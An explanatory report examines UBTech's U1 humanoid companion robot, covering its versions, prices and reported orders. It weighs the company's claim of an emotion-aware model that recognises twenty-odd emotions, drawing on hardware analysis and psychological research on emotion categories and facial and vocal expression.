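# UBTech's U1 companion robot and its emotion-aware language model

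## What is the U1, and what has UBTech said about its emotional abilities?

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin that the Chinese company UBTech sells as a companion. It holds conversations, moves its head and face, and keeps eye contact. UBTech unveiled it in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026 and said its AI model can recognise more than twenty emotional states with over 90 percent accuracy. Almost everything published about that ability originates with the company.

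### From factory robots to a consumer brand

Zhou Jian, who uses the name James Zhou in English, founded UBTech in 2012 and is still its chairman and chief executive. The company has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since December 2023. It became known for its work in industry, where its Walker S humanoids carry bins, load machines and sort parcels. Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026) reports that UBTech delivered 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, for 820 million yuan. That was about two-fifths of its revenue for the year, which CnTechPost's *Chinese robot maker UBTech expands into consumer market with new brand* (2026) puts at 2.001 billion yuan. In the first half of 2026, it sold another 921 and lost 338.8 million yuan overall, according to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

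UBTech already sold cat litter boxes and pet feeders to households, but an adult-sized humanoid for the home was nearly new for the whole industry. The market researcher IDC, as quoted by the business site KrASIA, counted about 18,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2025. Less than 0.8 percent of them, or fewer than 150 machines, went to private homes.

UBTech announced its consumer brand, UWORLD, on 20 May 2026. 阿尔法工场's *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？* (2026) points out that the company chose the date deliberately because it is an unofficial lovers' day in China. At the launch six weeks later, Zhou set out a three-stage plan in which robots first take over dangerous and repetitive work, then provide companionship and services in daily life, and finally the boundary between people and machines fades. The U1 belongs to the second stage.

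### Three versions, and no housework

The U1 comes in three versions: the Lite, the Pro and the Ultra. The dollar prices below are for buyers outside China and come from eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders*.

| Version | Body | Walks? | Price in China | Price abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | Half body | No | 119,800 yuan | $27,500 |
| U1 Pro | Full body, male or female | No | 169,800 yuan | $35,000 |
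| U1 Ultra | Full body, male or female | Yes | 990,000 yuan (male), 880,000 yuan (female) | Up to $179,995 |

The Lite's price of 119,800 yuan was about $17,600 at the exchange rate of the time, so a foreign buyer pays over 50% more for it.

The Ultra costs more than the Pro, and the extra money buys movement. The Lite weighs under 14 kilograms and has 24 motorized joints, while the Ultra has more than 60 and can walk and dance, according to 文 (2026), in *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人*. The Pro has arms and legs but cannot walk on its own. In *不做家务、只陪聊天，最高99万元的仿生机器人真要进家了*, 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, describes the Lite and the Pro as soft-jointed figures that sit or stand as their owner arranges them. The online catalogue entry *U1 Pro*, on humanoid.guide, gives the Pro a walking speed of 4 kilometres an hour, but the entry is labelled "Not Verified", and the reporters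 who covered the launch are the better source.

The full-size male figure is 183 centimetres tall and weighs 42 kilograms; the female figure is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 35.2 kilograms. All versions run for two to four hours on a charge. UBTech also says that an electronic skin detects where and how hard someone touches the robot, so the robot can respond to a hug.

Two of the company's physical figures need some care. UBTech credits the series with 88 degrees of freedom, which are separate directions in which joints can move. With 24 motorised joints in the Lite and some 60 in the Ultra, the number cannot describe every version, and it probably includes joints that only bend when a person bends them. The company also says that the U1 can reproduce up to 90 percent of "fundamental human movements". Two of the three versions cannot walk, so a good deal depends on which movements UBTech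 counted. (This 90 percent has nothing to do with the 90 percent for emotions, although the two stand in neighbouring sentences of the company's press release.)

None of the three does housework. UBTech states that the U1 cannot sweep or cook, as 快科技's *99万机器人伴侣续航仅2—4小时* (2026) reports, even though its list of uses for the series includes "premium domestic service applications". Zhou defended the price by arguing that if a robot can do chores, keep someone company and look attractive, "a price of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is not too expensive", as Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) reports, but the U1 does not meet the first condition. UBTech expects capable all-round household robots to take another five to ten years.

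### Presale, launch and orders

UBTech opened the presale on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June. It took more than 3,000 reservations in eight days, and its last count before the launch was "over 5,000". On 30 June, Zhou told the audience he had learned just before going on stage that there were more than 11,000 orders. About half an hour later Michael Tam, who runs UWORLD, gave a higher figure, and the company settled on 13,361.

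The total is UBTech's own figure and covers both online and offline channels. It is more than twelve times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025, but it is unclear how many of the orders will become sales. 李 reports in *机器人女友来了！优必选重磅首发，最高售价99万元* that a deposit of 3,000 yuan, payable until 15 July, secured a place in the first batch, but does not say whether it was refundable. If all 13,361 customers paid that deposit, UBTech had collected about 40 million yuan. At full price, the same orders would be worth at least 1.6 billion yuan, even if every customer chose the Lite.

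Many of these customers also seem to have signed up before they knew the price. UBTech announced prices only near the end of a three-hour event, according to 杨 and 王's *机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板* (2026), and Zhou's 11,000 orders came before that. Within hours, the two reporters found the Pro on JD.com with a coupon for 10,000 yuan off. The day after the launch, 凤凰网科技 pointed out that the number that matters is how many buyers go on to pay the balance, due by 15 July. UBTech's interim results, published six weeks after that deadline, contain no order count for the U1. humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* (2026) had already noted that the launch announcement did not break down paid orders.

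UBTech planned to ship the first robots on 16 September, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026), and executives promised 10,000 deliveries by the end of the year. 杨 (2026) reported in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？* that the company said on 28 September that deliveries had begun, but staff at its JD.com shop said the same day that they had not.

Accounts of the launch differ by a day because of time zones. UBTECH (2026) issued its English press release at 22:27 on 30 June, US Eastern time, which was the morning of 1 July in Shenzhen. Copies of the text carry either date.

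### The intended buyers

UBTech sells the U1 only to adults, and its purchase terms also restrict use to adults. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) reports that staff at the launch repeated this rule. The company aims the robot mainly at people who live alone and older people whose children have left home. According to its press release, China has more than 90 million adults in the first group and 118 million people in the second, and an estimated 10 to 20 percent of people living alone meet the clinical criteria for a mental disorder. UBTech also sells the U1 to businesses, for uses including reception desks, elder care, exhibitions and "psychological support".

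UBTech also plans to give away 100 U1 robots in 2026 through a charitable scheme, each customised to reproduce the face and voice of a particular person. The groups it names as recipients include children growing up apart from one or both parents. UBTech does not explain in the release how giving a robot to a child fits with terms that forbid children to use the product.

### What UBTech claims about emotions

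A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces and interprets language. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word and adjusting it after each error. With enough training, it can carry on a conversation. Some models also take in pictures or sound, so their input can include a frown or a tone of voice.

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from outward signs such as their face, voice, words and posture. The system receives a recording or a sentence and returns a label, without access to the feeling itself. If someone mutters that everything is fine, a coarse system might return "negative". A fine-grained system has to choose between emotions such as disappointment, embarrassment and a sense of grievance, which can look and sound much alike.

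General-purpose models can already do some of this. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two leading families of multimodal models, GPT-4 and Claude, with human participants on scenes of people talking. They gave the models the pictures alone, the dialogue alone, or both. The models showed an early form of the human ability to recognise emotions and reason about them. Pictures of the speakers somewhat lowered the models' performance on basic emotions but improved it on compound ones. A model's score therefore depends on its input as well as its ability, so any figure for emotion recognition needs a description of the test.

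In its release, UBTECH (2026) says the U1 runs on "the world's first emotion-aware LLM designed for long-term companionship". The company says this model can recognise "more than 20 fine-grained emotional states" with "an accuracy rate exceeding 90%". A separate component, Agent Memory OS, is meant to let the robot keep what it learns about its owner from one conversation to the next. UBTech describes it as "a cross-temporal memory system" intended to support "a persistent digital life framework".

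UBTech's "world's first" claim is that its model is the first designed for long-term companionship, not the first to recognise emotions. The claim depends on the designers' intent, so an earlier emotion-recognising model from a competitor would not refute it.

In the Chinese version, 杜 (2026), *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万*, reports a 情感大模型 (literally "emotional large model") that can identify "twenty-odd" fine-grained emotions. The term "emotion-aware" appears only in the English text. The Chinese term could equally describe a model that expresses emotion, a separate skill that UBTech also advertises. The U1's face has 19 motorised movements, and the company cites more than 300 composite micro-expressions.

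杜 attributes the claims to Tan Min, and KrASIA attributes them to Michael Tam. Both names refer to UBTech's chief brand officer, who also heads its consumer robot division. Tan and Tam are the Mandarin and Cantonese spellings of his surname. Global Times took the figures from a press release UBTech sent it, and other outlets repeated the sentence almost word for word. The many reports of the claim therefore all come from the company's marketing side.

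The model may be called "Resonance-LM", but that name comes from an unverified entry in humanoid.guide's catalogue. UBTech's interim results refer to an "emotional resonance large model", which makes the name plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### What UBTech has left out

UBTech does not list the twenty-odd emotions in its press release or cite a technical paper. It also does not say who decided which answers were right or what it tested the emotional model on, such as actors' recordings, written sentences or real conversations with owners. Without the list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the categories are as different as joy and rage or as similar as annoyance and irritation, and the accuracy figure means something different in each case.

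UBTECH's interim results of 28 August give less detail than the release. They describe the U1's emotional interaction and long-term memory in general terms and mention a model for "active empathetic dialogue" with several personas, but they omit the twenty emotional states and the 90 percent figure.

In the same document, UBTech gives more detail about its other technology than about the emotional model. It reports a 75 percent success rate for robots loading and unloading goods in laboratory settings, names a public benchmark on which its robot-control research ranked first, and says it has released the code and weights of Thinker, its general model for robots, for anyone to download. For the emotional model, it promises to keep improving "long-term memory, natural interaction, and personalized companionship capabilities".

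## How is the emotional model said to work?

UBTech describes a loop in which cameras and microphones collect signs of the user's mood, a fast component reacts within about half a second, a much larger and slower one handles harder questions, and the robot answers with its voice, lips and face. The company has named these parts and given speeds for some of them, but has not published a diagram or paper explaining how they connect.

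### Sensors

The company lists five kinds of cue: facial expression, body language, voice, dialect and general demeanour. The robot has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest and microphones to pick them up, according to the news agency AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). Heyupnow's *Beyond a Machine*, a post on a shop's blog, mentions a pair of cameras, eye tracking that works within milliseconds, and six microphones. A sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software can use the differences to work out where the speaker is and turn the robot's head that way.

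Dialect affects how the system reads the emotional signs on the list, though it is not one itself. Chinese speakers use pitch to tell words apart, but their pitch also changes when they are upset. A system that mistakes one dialect for another can therefore get both the words and the feeling wrong. UBTech does not say in its press release which dialects the U1 handles.

The emotional model may also use touch. 顾 (2026), in *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, quotes a claim that the robot can sense the user's heartbeat during a hug. A pulse would give some indication of how agitated a person is, but joy, fear and climbing stairs can all raise it. UBTech has not said that the emotional model uses touch or pulse, and the skin may simply trigger a fixed response to a hug.

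### A fast brain and a slow one

UBTECH calls the core of the system a "biomimetic fast-and-slow brain architecture" and says it draws on cognitive neuroscience. The fast half is a "500-millisecond intuitive response system". The slow half does "deep reasoning" with models that have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between fast and slow thinking in psychology, and AI researchers have applied it to emotion recognition. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu et al., 2026), for example, proposes combining the two to reason about emotions from several kinds of input.

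In the U1, the two terms probably describe an ordinary engineering compromise between a small model, which answers quickly and fits on a cheap chip, and a large one, which contains much more knowledge but needs a rack of expensive hardware.

UBTech's release does not say where each half of the model runs. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the slow half's 200 billion parameters would take up at least 100 gigabytes of memory. A battery-powered robot at this price is very unlikely to carry that much, so the slow half almost certainly runs on remote servers. TechEBlog's *UBTECH UWORLD U1 Robots Humanoid* does describe the robots as connected to cloud services over Wi-Fi. The fast half probably runs inside the robot, because otherwise the robot would freeze whenever the Wi-Fi dropped, although a trip to a server and back could fit into 500 milliseconds on a good connection.

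Reporters describe the two halves differently. 顾 describes one as quick reaction and the other as long-term memory. KrASIA reports that they work together, so the robot can keep up a conversation while following changes in the user's emotions over a long period. UBTech lists its memory system separately from both halves, so 顾 may have merged two components.

It is also unclear what the 500 milliseconds measure. People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, so a spoken answer after half a second would feel only a little slow. But the unverified entry on humanoid.guide gives the figure as "glass to action" latency, the time from light entering the camera to a movement. If that is right, the robot takes half a second to turn its head or raise its eyebrows, and could take much longer to answer a question. The fast brain might fill the gap with a nod or a short "mm"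 while the slow one prepares a reply. That would be a sensible design, but UBTech has not said that it uses it.

### Voice and face

Once the system has a reply, software has to turn the text into speech and a controller has to move the face to match. UBTech says the lips follow the speech within 20 milliseconds, a mismatch few people would notice. This is one of the easier parts of the design because the robot produces both the sound and the movement, so it can delay the sound until the motors are ready. The 20-millisecond figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly the U1 understands a person.

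Accounts of the face differ. UBTech has cited 19 motorised movements, 顾 gives the face 24 degrees of freedom, and Heyupnow describes a "33-axis facial tendon network". The shop's post divides the Pro's 88 degrees of freedom into 64 passive and 24 active ones, with five of the active ones in the neck. The other 19 match UBTech's figure, so 顾's figure for the face probably includes the neck, and the Pro probably has no motors below it. This does not explain the 33, unless it counts tendons instead of motors. If the Pro has no motors below the neck, it can respond to a hug with facial expressions, head movements and speech, but it cannot move its arms to return the hug.

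### Speaking without a wake word

Most voice assistants wait for a fixed phrase, such as "Hey Siri", before they respond. The U1 has a "proactive care engine" that is meant to make the phrase unnecessary. UBTECH says the engine uses "environmental awareness" to respond to contextual cues and social situations, and KrASIA reports that the robot can decide for itself when to step in. ITBear's *优必选全尺寸超仿生人形机器人U1发布，高颜值高智能开启陪伴新体验* (2026) gives the goal as a robot that 会看眼色, an idiom that means being able to read people's looks and act accordingly.

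Without a wake word, the software has to determine whether a remark is meant for the robot, for someone else in the room or for nobody, and whether the voice belongs to a person or a television. It also has to judge whether a user who has gone quiet wants company or to be left alone. The cameras and microphones have to keep running, which uses power on a machine that lasts two to four hours on a charge.

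UBTech has not explained how the engine makes these decisions. The simplest version would be a list of rules, such as offering a drink if the user looks tired and has not spoken for ten minutes. A more ambitious version would regularly give a language model a description of the scene and ask whether the robot should speak. Both would fit the company's description, but they would behave very differently in situations nobody had planned for.

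Heyupnow gives two examples of what the engine might do, and only one needs emotion recognition. The robot could remind an elderly person about health monitoring, which needs only a clock and a calendar. It could also adjust the air conditioning for a tired user, which would require it to judge the user's state, guess what would help, and connect to the air conditioner.

### One evening, step by step

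UBTech's own example is a user who comes home late from work. Such an evening would pass through the system roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The cameras and microphones pick up someone coming in | Sensors reported; constant operation inferred from the lack of a wake word |
| Recognition | Software identifies the owner and compares the hour with the usual one | Inferred; Heyupnow says the memory system covers people, habits and timelines |
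| Reading the mood | The emotional model returns a state such as fatigue | UBTech claims the ability; the signals it would use here are inferred |
| Decision to speak | The care engine judges that this is a good moment | UBTech describes the function but not the method |
| First reaction | The robot turns its head, changes its expression and perhaps says a greeting, starting within 500 milliseconds | UBTech gives the time; the content is inferred |
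| Longer talk | The user complains about a manager, and the robot passes the words to the large model on a server | UBTech gives the model's size; the server and the handover are inferred |
| Reply | The robot speaks, with its lips in step and a matching expression | UBTech describes the lip movement; the choice of expression is inferred |
| Help | The robot adjusts the air conditioning | Reported by Heyupnow; the link to the appliance is unexplained |
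| Storage | Agent Memory OS keeps a record of the evening | UBTech describes the purpose; the contents are inferred |

UBTech has described the system's inputs, its outputs and the speed of some steps. The inferred parts of this account mostly concern how the components in between pass results to one another.

The example is also an easy one, because someone who comes home from work at eleven at night is probably tired, and a program could guess that without using its cameras. People use context in the same way, so the robot can reasonably do so too. But showing the U1 greeting a late worker with sympathy would reveal little about whether it can read a face. A harder test would be a user who comes home late but delighted after a promotion.

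### Which processor does the work?

The press has published two conflicting descriptions of the computer inside the U1. Chang reported from Shenzhen that the emotional model runs locally on an RK3588, a processor from the Chinese chip company Rockchip. The News International's *UBTech launches U1 humanoid robots for emotional companionship in China* (2026) also names the chip, but its wording is so close to Chang's that it hardly counts as a second source. Heyupnow gives the robot "up to 200 TOPS" of on-device computing power, and humanoid.guide lists a "200 TOPS AI processor", but neither names the chip. UBTech's press release mentions neither the RK3588 nor the 200 TOPS figure.

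TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, and manufacturers use it to rate how fast a chip can run AI models. AutoCore (2025), a company that sells a robot platform built around the RK3588, lists the chip as having eight general-purpose processor cores, four fast and four energy-efficient, and a unit for AI calculations rated at 6 TOPS. The 200 TOPS figure is more than thirty times that rating.

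Adding one AI card to the RK3588 would not bring it to 200 TOPS. AutoCore combines the RK3588 with a separate Rockchip AI card and reaches 26 TOPS, so the card contributes 20. UBTech would need about ten such cards to reach 200.

The U1 may well contain two processors, with the RK3588 as the smaller. That would match how other companies use the chip. Deep Robotics, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots, uses it to coordinate twelve leg motors, according to Arm, the British company whose processor designs the chip uses. AutoCore uses it for motion control, merging sensor data and high-level decisions, and runs the language models on the card. In the U1, it could run the face and neck while a stronger chip handled the AI. But Chang reports that the emotional model itself runs on the RK3588, so this explanation works only if her report or her source is slightly wrong. The versions may also differ,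 with a cheap chip in the Lite and a strong one in the Ultra. However, humanoid.guide lists the 200 TOPS for the Pro, which is much closer in price to the Lite. The figure could also be a marketing total that includes more than one component.

The RK3588 could by itself run several programs that find a face, classify an expression or turn speech into text. Such programs can be small, with anything from a few million to a few hundred million parameters. A language model is more demanding because the chip has to read all of the model's parameters to produce each word. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 gigabytes. The memory usually paired with this chip delivers roughly 30 gigabytes per second, so the model could produce at most about ten words per second, which is still faster than people talk.

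The delay before the first word is a bigger problem, because the model must first process its instructions and the recent conversation. For 500 words of text, a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 3 trillion operations, which would take a 6-TOPS unit half a second at its full rated speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed, and the cameras need the same unit, so UBTech's 500 milliseconds would pass before the robot spoke. At 200 TOPS, the same step would take about 15 milliseconds. Engineers can shorten the wait by keeping earlier results in memory or using a smaller model, but AutoCore offers the extra card for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that models of that size need it.

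Chang's report is therefore believable if "emotional model" means a compact program that recognises moods and perhaps produces short replies. The model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs too much memory to run on the robot, even with a 200-TOPS chip. Chang also reports that all of the robot's data stays on the device, which cannot be true if the robot uses a model on a server. KrASIA's version, in which the robot avoids uploads "unless necessary", fits the design better.

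### Separate classifiers or a single model

Engineers usually build a system like this in one of two ways. The older way is a chain of separate programs. One classifies the facial expression, another classifies the tone of voice, and a third transcribes the speech. A further step weighs the results and produces a label, such as "tired, 70 percent". The language model then receives only a written message like "The user said it was fine. The user seems tired."

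The classifiers in this design are small enough for a cheap chip, and engineers can test or replace each one separately. But the label can leave out important information. If someone says "great, thanks" in a flat voice after hearing bad news, the label might be "neutral", and the language model then receives a cheerful sentence with no sign that anything is wrong. Any mistake by a classifier also carries through to the reply.

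The newer approach uses a single multimodal model that takes in sound or images directly. An encoder turns the input into numbers that the model processes alongside text, so hesitation, a sigh or a strained laugh can influence the answer even if nobody has defined a category for it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared human participants with GPT-4 and Claude models that handled pictures this way. This approach needs more computing power, and its errors are harder to trace because the model may never produce the labels that an engineer could check in a chain of classifiers.

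*A Unified Spoken Language Model with Injected Emotional-Attribution Thinking for Human-Like Interaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second design can handle emotions. The team, from China Telecom's research institute, built training data that includes the user's emotional state and its cause in the model's internal reasoning. The aim is for the model to use the emotion in working out a reply, instead of learning it as a separate answer. The first of two training stages teaches the model to match speech with text. With the late worker, such a model would try to link the weary voice to a cause, such as the quarrel with the manager, and reply to both. The model works with speech, so a robot that also reads faces and posture would need more.

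UBTech says in its press release that the language model recognises the twenty-odd states, and it doesn't mention separate classifiers, which suggests a single model. Humanoid.guide and Heyupnow both call the model Resonance-LM, but the name doesn't indicate how it is designed.

The technical details suggest the chain instead. Heyupnow describes the robot as running multiple models at once for vision tracking, voice processing and emotion recognition, which is close to a definition of the chain. An accuracy figure for a fixed number of states is also typical of a classifier, although engineers can make a single model choose from a list too. Customers could talk to a digital version of their robot in a phone app before they had the machine itself, from launch day according to 顾 or from 15 July according to Heyupnow. The part that holds the conversation can therefore work without the robot's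 eyes, skin or processor.

A mixture of the two designs fits these reports best. Small programs on the robot would recognise faces, voices and moods, and a large language model on a server would receive the words together with a label or a short description. This design is more likely than not, but the evidence is a press release, a shop's blog and an unverified catalogue entry, and a single multimodal model on the server remains quite possible. The design affects what the 90 percent claim means, because UBTech has not said whether it tested a small classifier inside the robot, the large model, or both working together.

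## Can twenty emotions be told apart?

UBTech's emotional model, however it was built, has to pick one of twenty-odd states for a given moment. That makes sense only if there are at least that many kinds of emotion and an observer can tell them apart. Psychologists have argued about this for more than fifty years. People report more than twenty different feelings and have words for many more, but their faces and voices alone seem to reveal far fewer. A machine that could tell twenty apart would have to get much of its information from what the user says and what has happened to them.

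### Doubts about the number

No named commentator on the U1 seems to have argued that twenty emotions do not exist. The South African technology site Stuff (2026) comes closest, repeating UBTech's figures and then adding, "We'll believe that when we see it." That is a doubt about whether this robot performs as advertised, and it would apply equally to a robot that claimed to recognise six emotions.

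Other reporters had different worries. Kenney (2026), in *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale*, complains of "a lot of buzzwords" in UBTech's description but repeats the claim about twenty emotional states as fact. Cheng (2026), in *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, asks whether the emotional interaction will outlast its novelty. The online debate that Global Times described was about the robot's price and human relationships. 顾 accepts that companion robots can recognise emotions but argues that they have none of their own.

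This doubt is much easier to find among people who study emotion recognition in general. Edward Kang, who researches speech emotion recognition at New York University, points out in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is. It could be a private experience, a bodily response, a pattern in the brain or some combination. Machine learning needs clearly defined categories and signs that a sensor can measure. To get these, developers have traditionally hired actors to smile for "happiness" and shout for "anger", and a system trained on their performances learns what Kang calls caricatures. Kang was not discussing the U1, but his objection applies to any fixed list of emotions, and a longer list only adds more boundaries for developers to define.

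### Six emotions, 27, or two dimensions

The short list comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), he and Wallace Friesen reported on 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore, a people in the highlands of New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. They told each person a brief story, such as one about someone whose child had died, and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. The Fore mostly chose the face a Westerner would have chosen, although the adults often failed to tell fear from surprise. Ekman concluded that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, each with its own facial expression. The usual six are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

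Picking one photograph out of three is an easy test, since a guess is right a third of the time. Ekman is also best known for a short list of six emotions, but in a later chapter, *Basic Emotions* (1999), he listed fifteen, including embarrassment, guilt, relief and pride in achievement, which is fairly close to UBTech's twenty.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner distinguished more than twenty emotions in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They showed 2,185 short videos, about five seconds long on average, to 853 Americans online. Some viewers typed their own words for what they felt, others chose from a list of 34 emotions, and the rest scored the clips on 14 scales such as pleasantness, arousal and fairness. The researchers then looked for patterns that held up from one set of viewers to another. An emotion such as nostalgia counted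 as its own category if different people reported it for the same clips and it was not simply a mixture of other answers.

By that test, 27 of the 34 emotions were distinct. The seven that failed were contempt, disappointment, envy, guilt, pride, sympathy and triumph. Failing the test doesn't prove that guilt isn't a real emotion, because a five-second clip of a stranger can make someone laugh or flinch but gives them very little to feel guilty about. Different material would probably have produced a different number, so 27 is better read as "more than two dozen" than as an exact count.

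Two other features of the study matter more for the U1. Cowen and Keltner found that the categories blend into one another, as anxiety does into fear and fear into horror, so a program that must choose one label will often be choosing between two reasonable answers. They also studied only what viewers said they felt, not whether someone watching the viewers' faces could have worked it out.

James Russell proposed a simpler scheme in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). He argued that feelings differ mainly in how pleasant they are and how much arousal, or bodily activation, they involve. When he had people sort and scale 28 words for feelings, the words fell roughly into a circle around those two dimensions. "Excited" is pleasant and high in arousal, "calm" is pleasant and low in arousal, and "gloomy" is unpleasant and low in arousal. The scheme puts fear and anger close together because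 both are unpleasant and high in arousal, but a frightened person and an angry person need different things from a companion.

Cowen and Keltner found that emotion categories captured their viewers' reports better than pleasantness and arousal did, though those dimensions can still be useful. Language models seem to contain both kinds of structure. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how such models represent more than twenty emotion categories, including Ekman's six. The categories were arranged much as people arrange them, with pleasantness and arousal as the main dimensions. Pushing a model towards a chosen emotion also changed the tone of its writing accordingly. A language model can therefore keep twenty emotion concepts apart, at least in text, but these findings don't show whether it can match each of them to the right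 person at the right moment.

The dimensions also give a rough idea of how serious a companion robot's mistake is. If the U1 mistakes disappointment for sadness, its reply will probably still be tolerable, but mistaking rage for joy will upset the owner much more.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the idea that there is a fixed set of emotions to count. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs each emotion in the moment by interpreting signals from the body, using past experience and the concepts a person has learned. A racing heart might become fear before an exam and excitement before a date. On this view, "anger" covers a varied collection of episodes. One angry person shouts, another goes quiet, and a third smiles politely.

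On this view, the number of emotions depends on the concepts that a person and their culture use, so there could be twenty or two hundred. But Barrett denies that each emotion has a reliable outward sign that a camera could detect, which is a bigger problem for UBTech than any dispute about the total.

### Feeling an emotion and naming it

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow if feeling an emotion, naming it and showing it are treated separately. A person can feel an emotion without having a word for it, or name it correctly without showing it. For the U1 to identify an emotion, its owner must be in one of the twenty-odd states and show it, and checking the robot's answer requires someone who can name the state correctly.

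The evidence about what people feel is fairly favourable to UBTech. Viewers in Cowen and Keltner's study distinguished more than twenty experiences in response to clips lasting a few seconds, and everyday life is more varied than those clips. But researchers can study feelings only through people's reports and measurements of the body, so a study of what people feel is always partly a study of the words they use.

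English has far more than twenty words for emotions. In *Emotion Knowledge* (1987), Phillip Shaver and colleagues asked American students to sort 135 of them. The students put them into five or six large families, such as joy, anger and sadness, with finer groups inside each. But people differ a good deal in how precisely they use these words. Some distinguish between irritated, disappointed and ashamed, while others use "bad" for all three. About one person in ten has marked difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, a trait called alexithymia. A U1 owner with this trait might be unable to say whether the robot was right to suggest "disappointed".

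Naming other people's emotions is harder still. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Dorottya Demszky and colleagues had people label 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions (a different set from Cowen and Keltner's 27) and "neutral". At least three people read each comment, and they could choose more than one label. At least two readers agreed on a label for 94 percent of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31 percent. Readers agreed most on gratitude, admiration and amusement, which people often state outright, and much less on grief and nervousness.

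These readers judged single comments without hearing a voice, seeing a face or knowing anything about the writer, so a U1 would get more information from its owner. Still, careful human readers often disagree when the list is this long. Anyone testing the emotional model has to settle these disagreements before marking its answers right or wrong.

### Evidence from faces and voices

The most thorough examination of faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science brought together five researchers who did not all start from the same theory, and they reviewed more than a thousand papers on Ekman's six emotions. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, how often they make it for other reasons, and whether the answers hold across cultures.

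The expected face for anger is a scowl, but adults in the studies scowled during only roughly 30 percent of their angry episodes. That is more often than chance, so a scowl is some evidence of anger. However, people also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or facing the sun. A robot that relied on scowls would miss most of its owner's anger and would sometimes offer comfort to someone who was only concentrating.

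Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols reached lower figures in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), which pooled studies of all six emotions. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13 percent of the time, or 23 percent when they also counted partial expressions. The rate was highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy replied in 2023 that the same results show a real link between emotion and expression, because the rates were well above zero. The two sides can both be right, since a link can be real and interesting to psychologists but still too weak for a product that has to interpret one person at a particular moment.

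Cowen, Disa Sauter, Tracy and Keltner made a more fundamental objection in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published alongside the Barrett review. They argued that most of the research in the review tested six stereotyped faces, and that the weak results for those six are weak evidence about expression in general. Real expressions also involve the head, hands, posture, timing and voice, and they occur in blends. In their view, a system that used all of these cues could distinguish dozens of emotions, and researchers should respond to the weak results by studying more signals and categories.

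There is evidence that twenty emotions can be told apart, but most of it concerns what observers see, and observers may all agree on an emotion that the person doesn't feel. In *What the Face Displays* (2020), Cowen and Keltner asked people to judge 1,500 photographs of natural expressions and found that they could distinguish 28 kinds of emotion. The researchers had gathered the photographs by searching for emotional expressions, so the faces were more expressive than most people's are when relaxing at home.

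The voice is somewhat similar. *Mapping 24 Emotions Conveyed by Brief Human Vocalization* (Cowen et al., 2019) found that listeners could distinguish 24 emotions in short sounds such as laughs, gasps, groans and sighs. *The Primacy of Categories in the Recognition of 12 Emotions* (Cowen et al., 2019) tested speech, using 2,519 recordings of actors expressing different emotions, and found that tone of voice conveyed at least 12 emotions to listeners in both the United States and India. The lower number is more relevant to the U1 because owners will mostly talk to it, but even that number comes from actors who were trying to be understood.

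Barrett and Cowen therefore disagree more about what better data would show than about the existing data. UBTech could in principle help settle this if it has video and audio of many owners over many months, along with reliable notes of what each person felt. If it trained the emotional model on actors, its results would support neither side.

### Emotions across languages

UBTech sells the U1 in China and abroad, so its emotion categories also have to work in more than one language. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared emotion words in 2,474 languages by looking at which meanings share a word. Persian has one word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. Pleasantness and arousal organised the vocabulary in every language family, but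 the finer divisions varied.

Chinese divides some kinds of emotion much more finely than English does. Jin Li, Lianqin Wang and Kurt Fischer collected 113 Chinese terms related to shame for *The Organisation of Chinese Shame Concepts* (2004). When Shaver and colleagues repeated their sorting task in China, shame formed a major family of its own, whereas American students had placed it within sadness. An English-speaking team's list of twenty emotions would probably leave out distinctions a Chinese owner makes every day, and a translated Chinese list would puzzle some foreign buyers.

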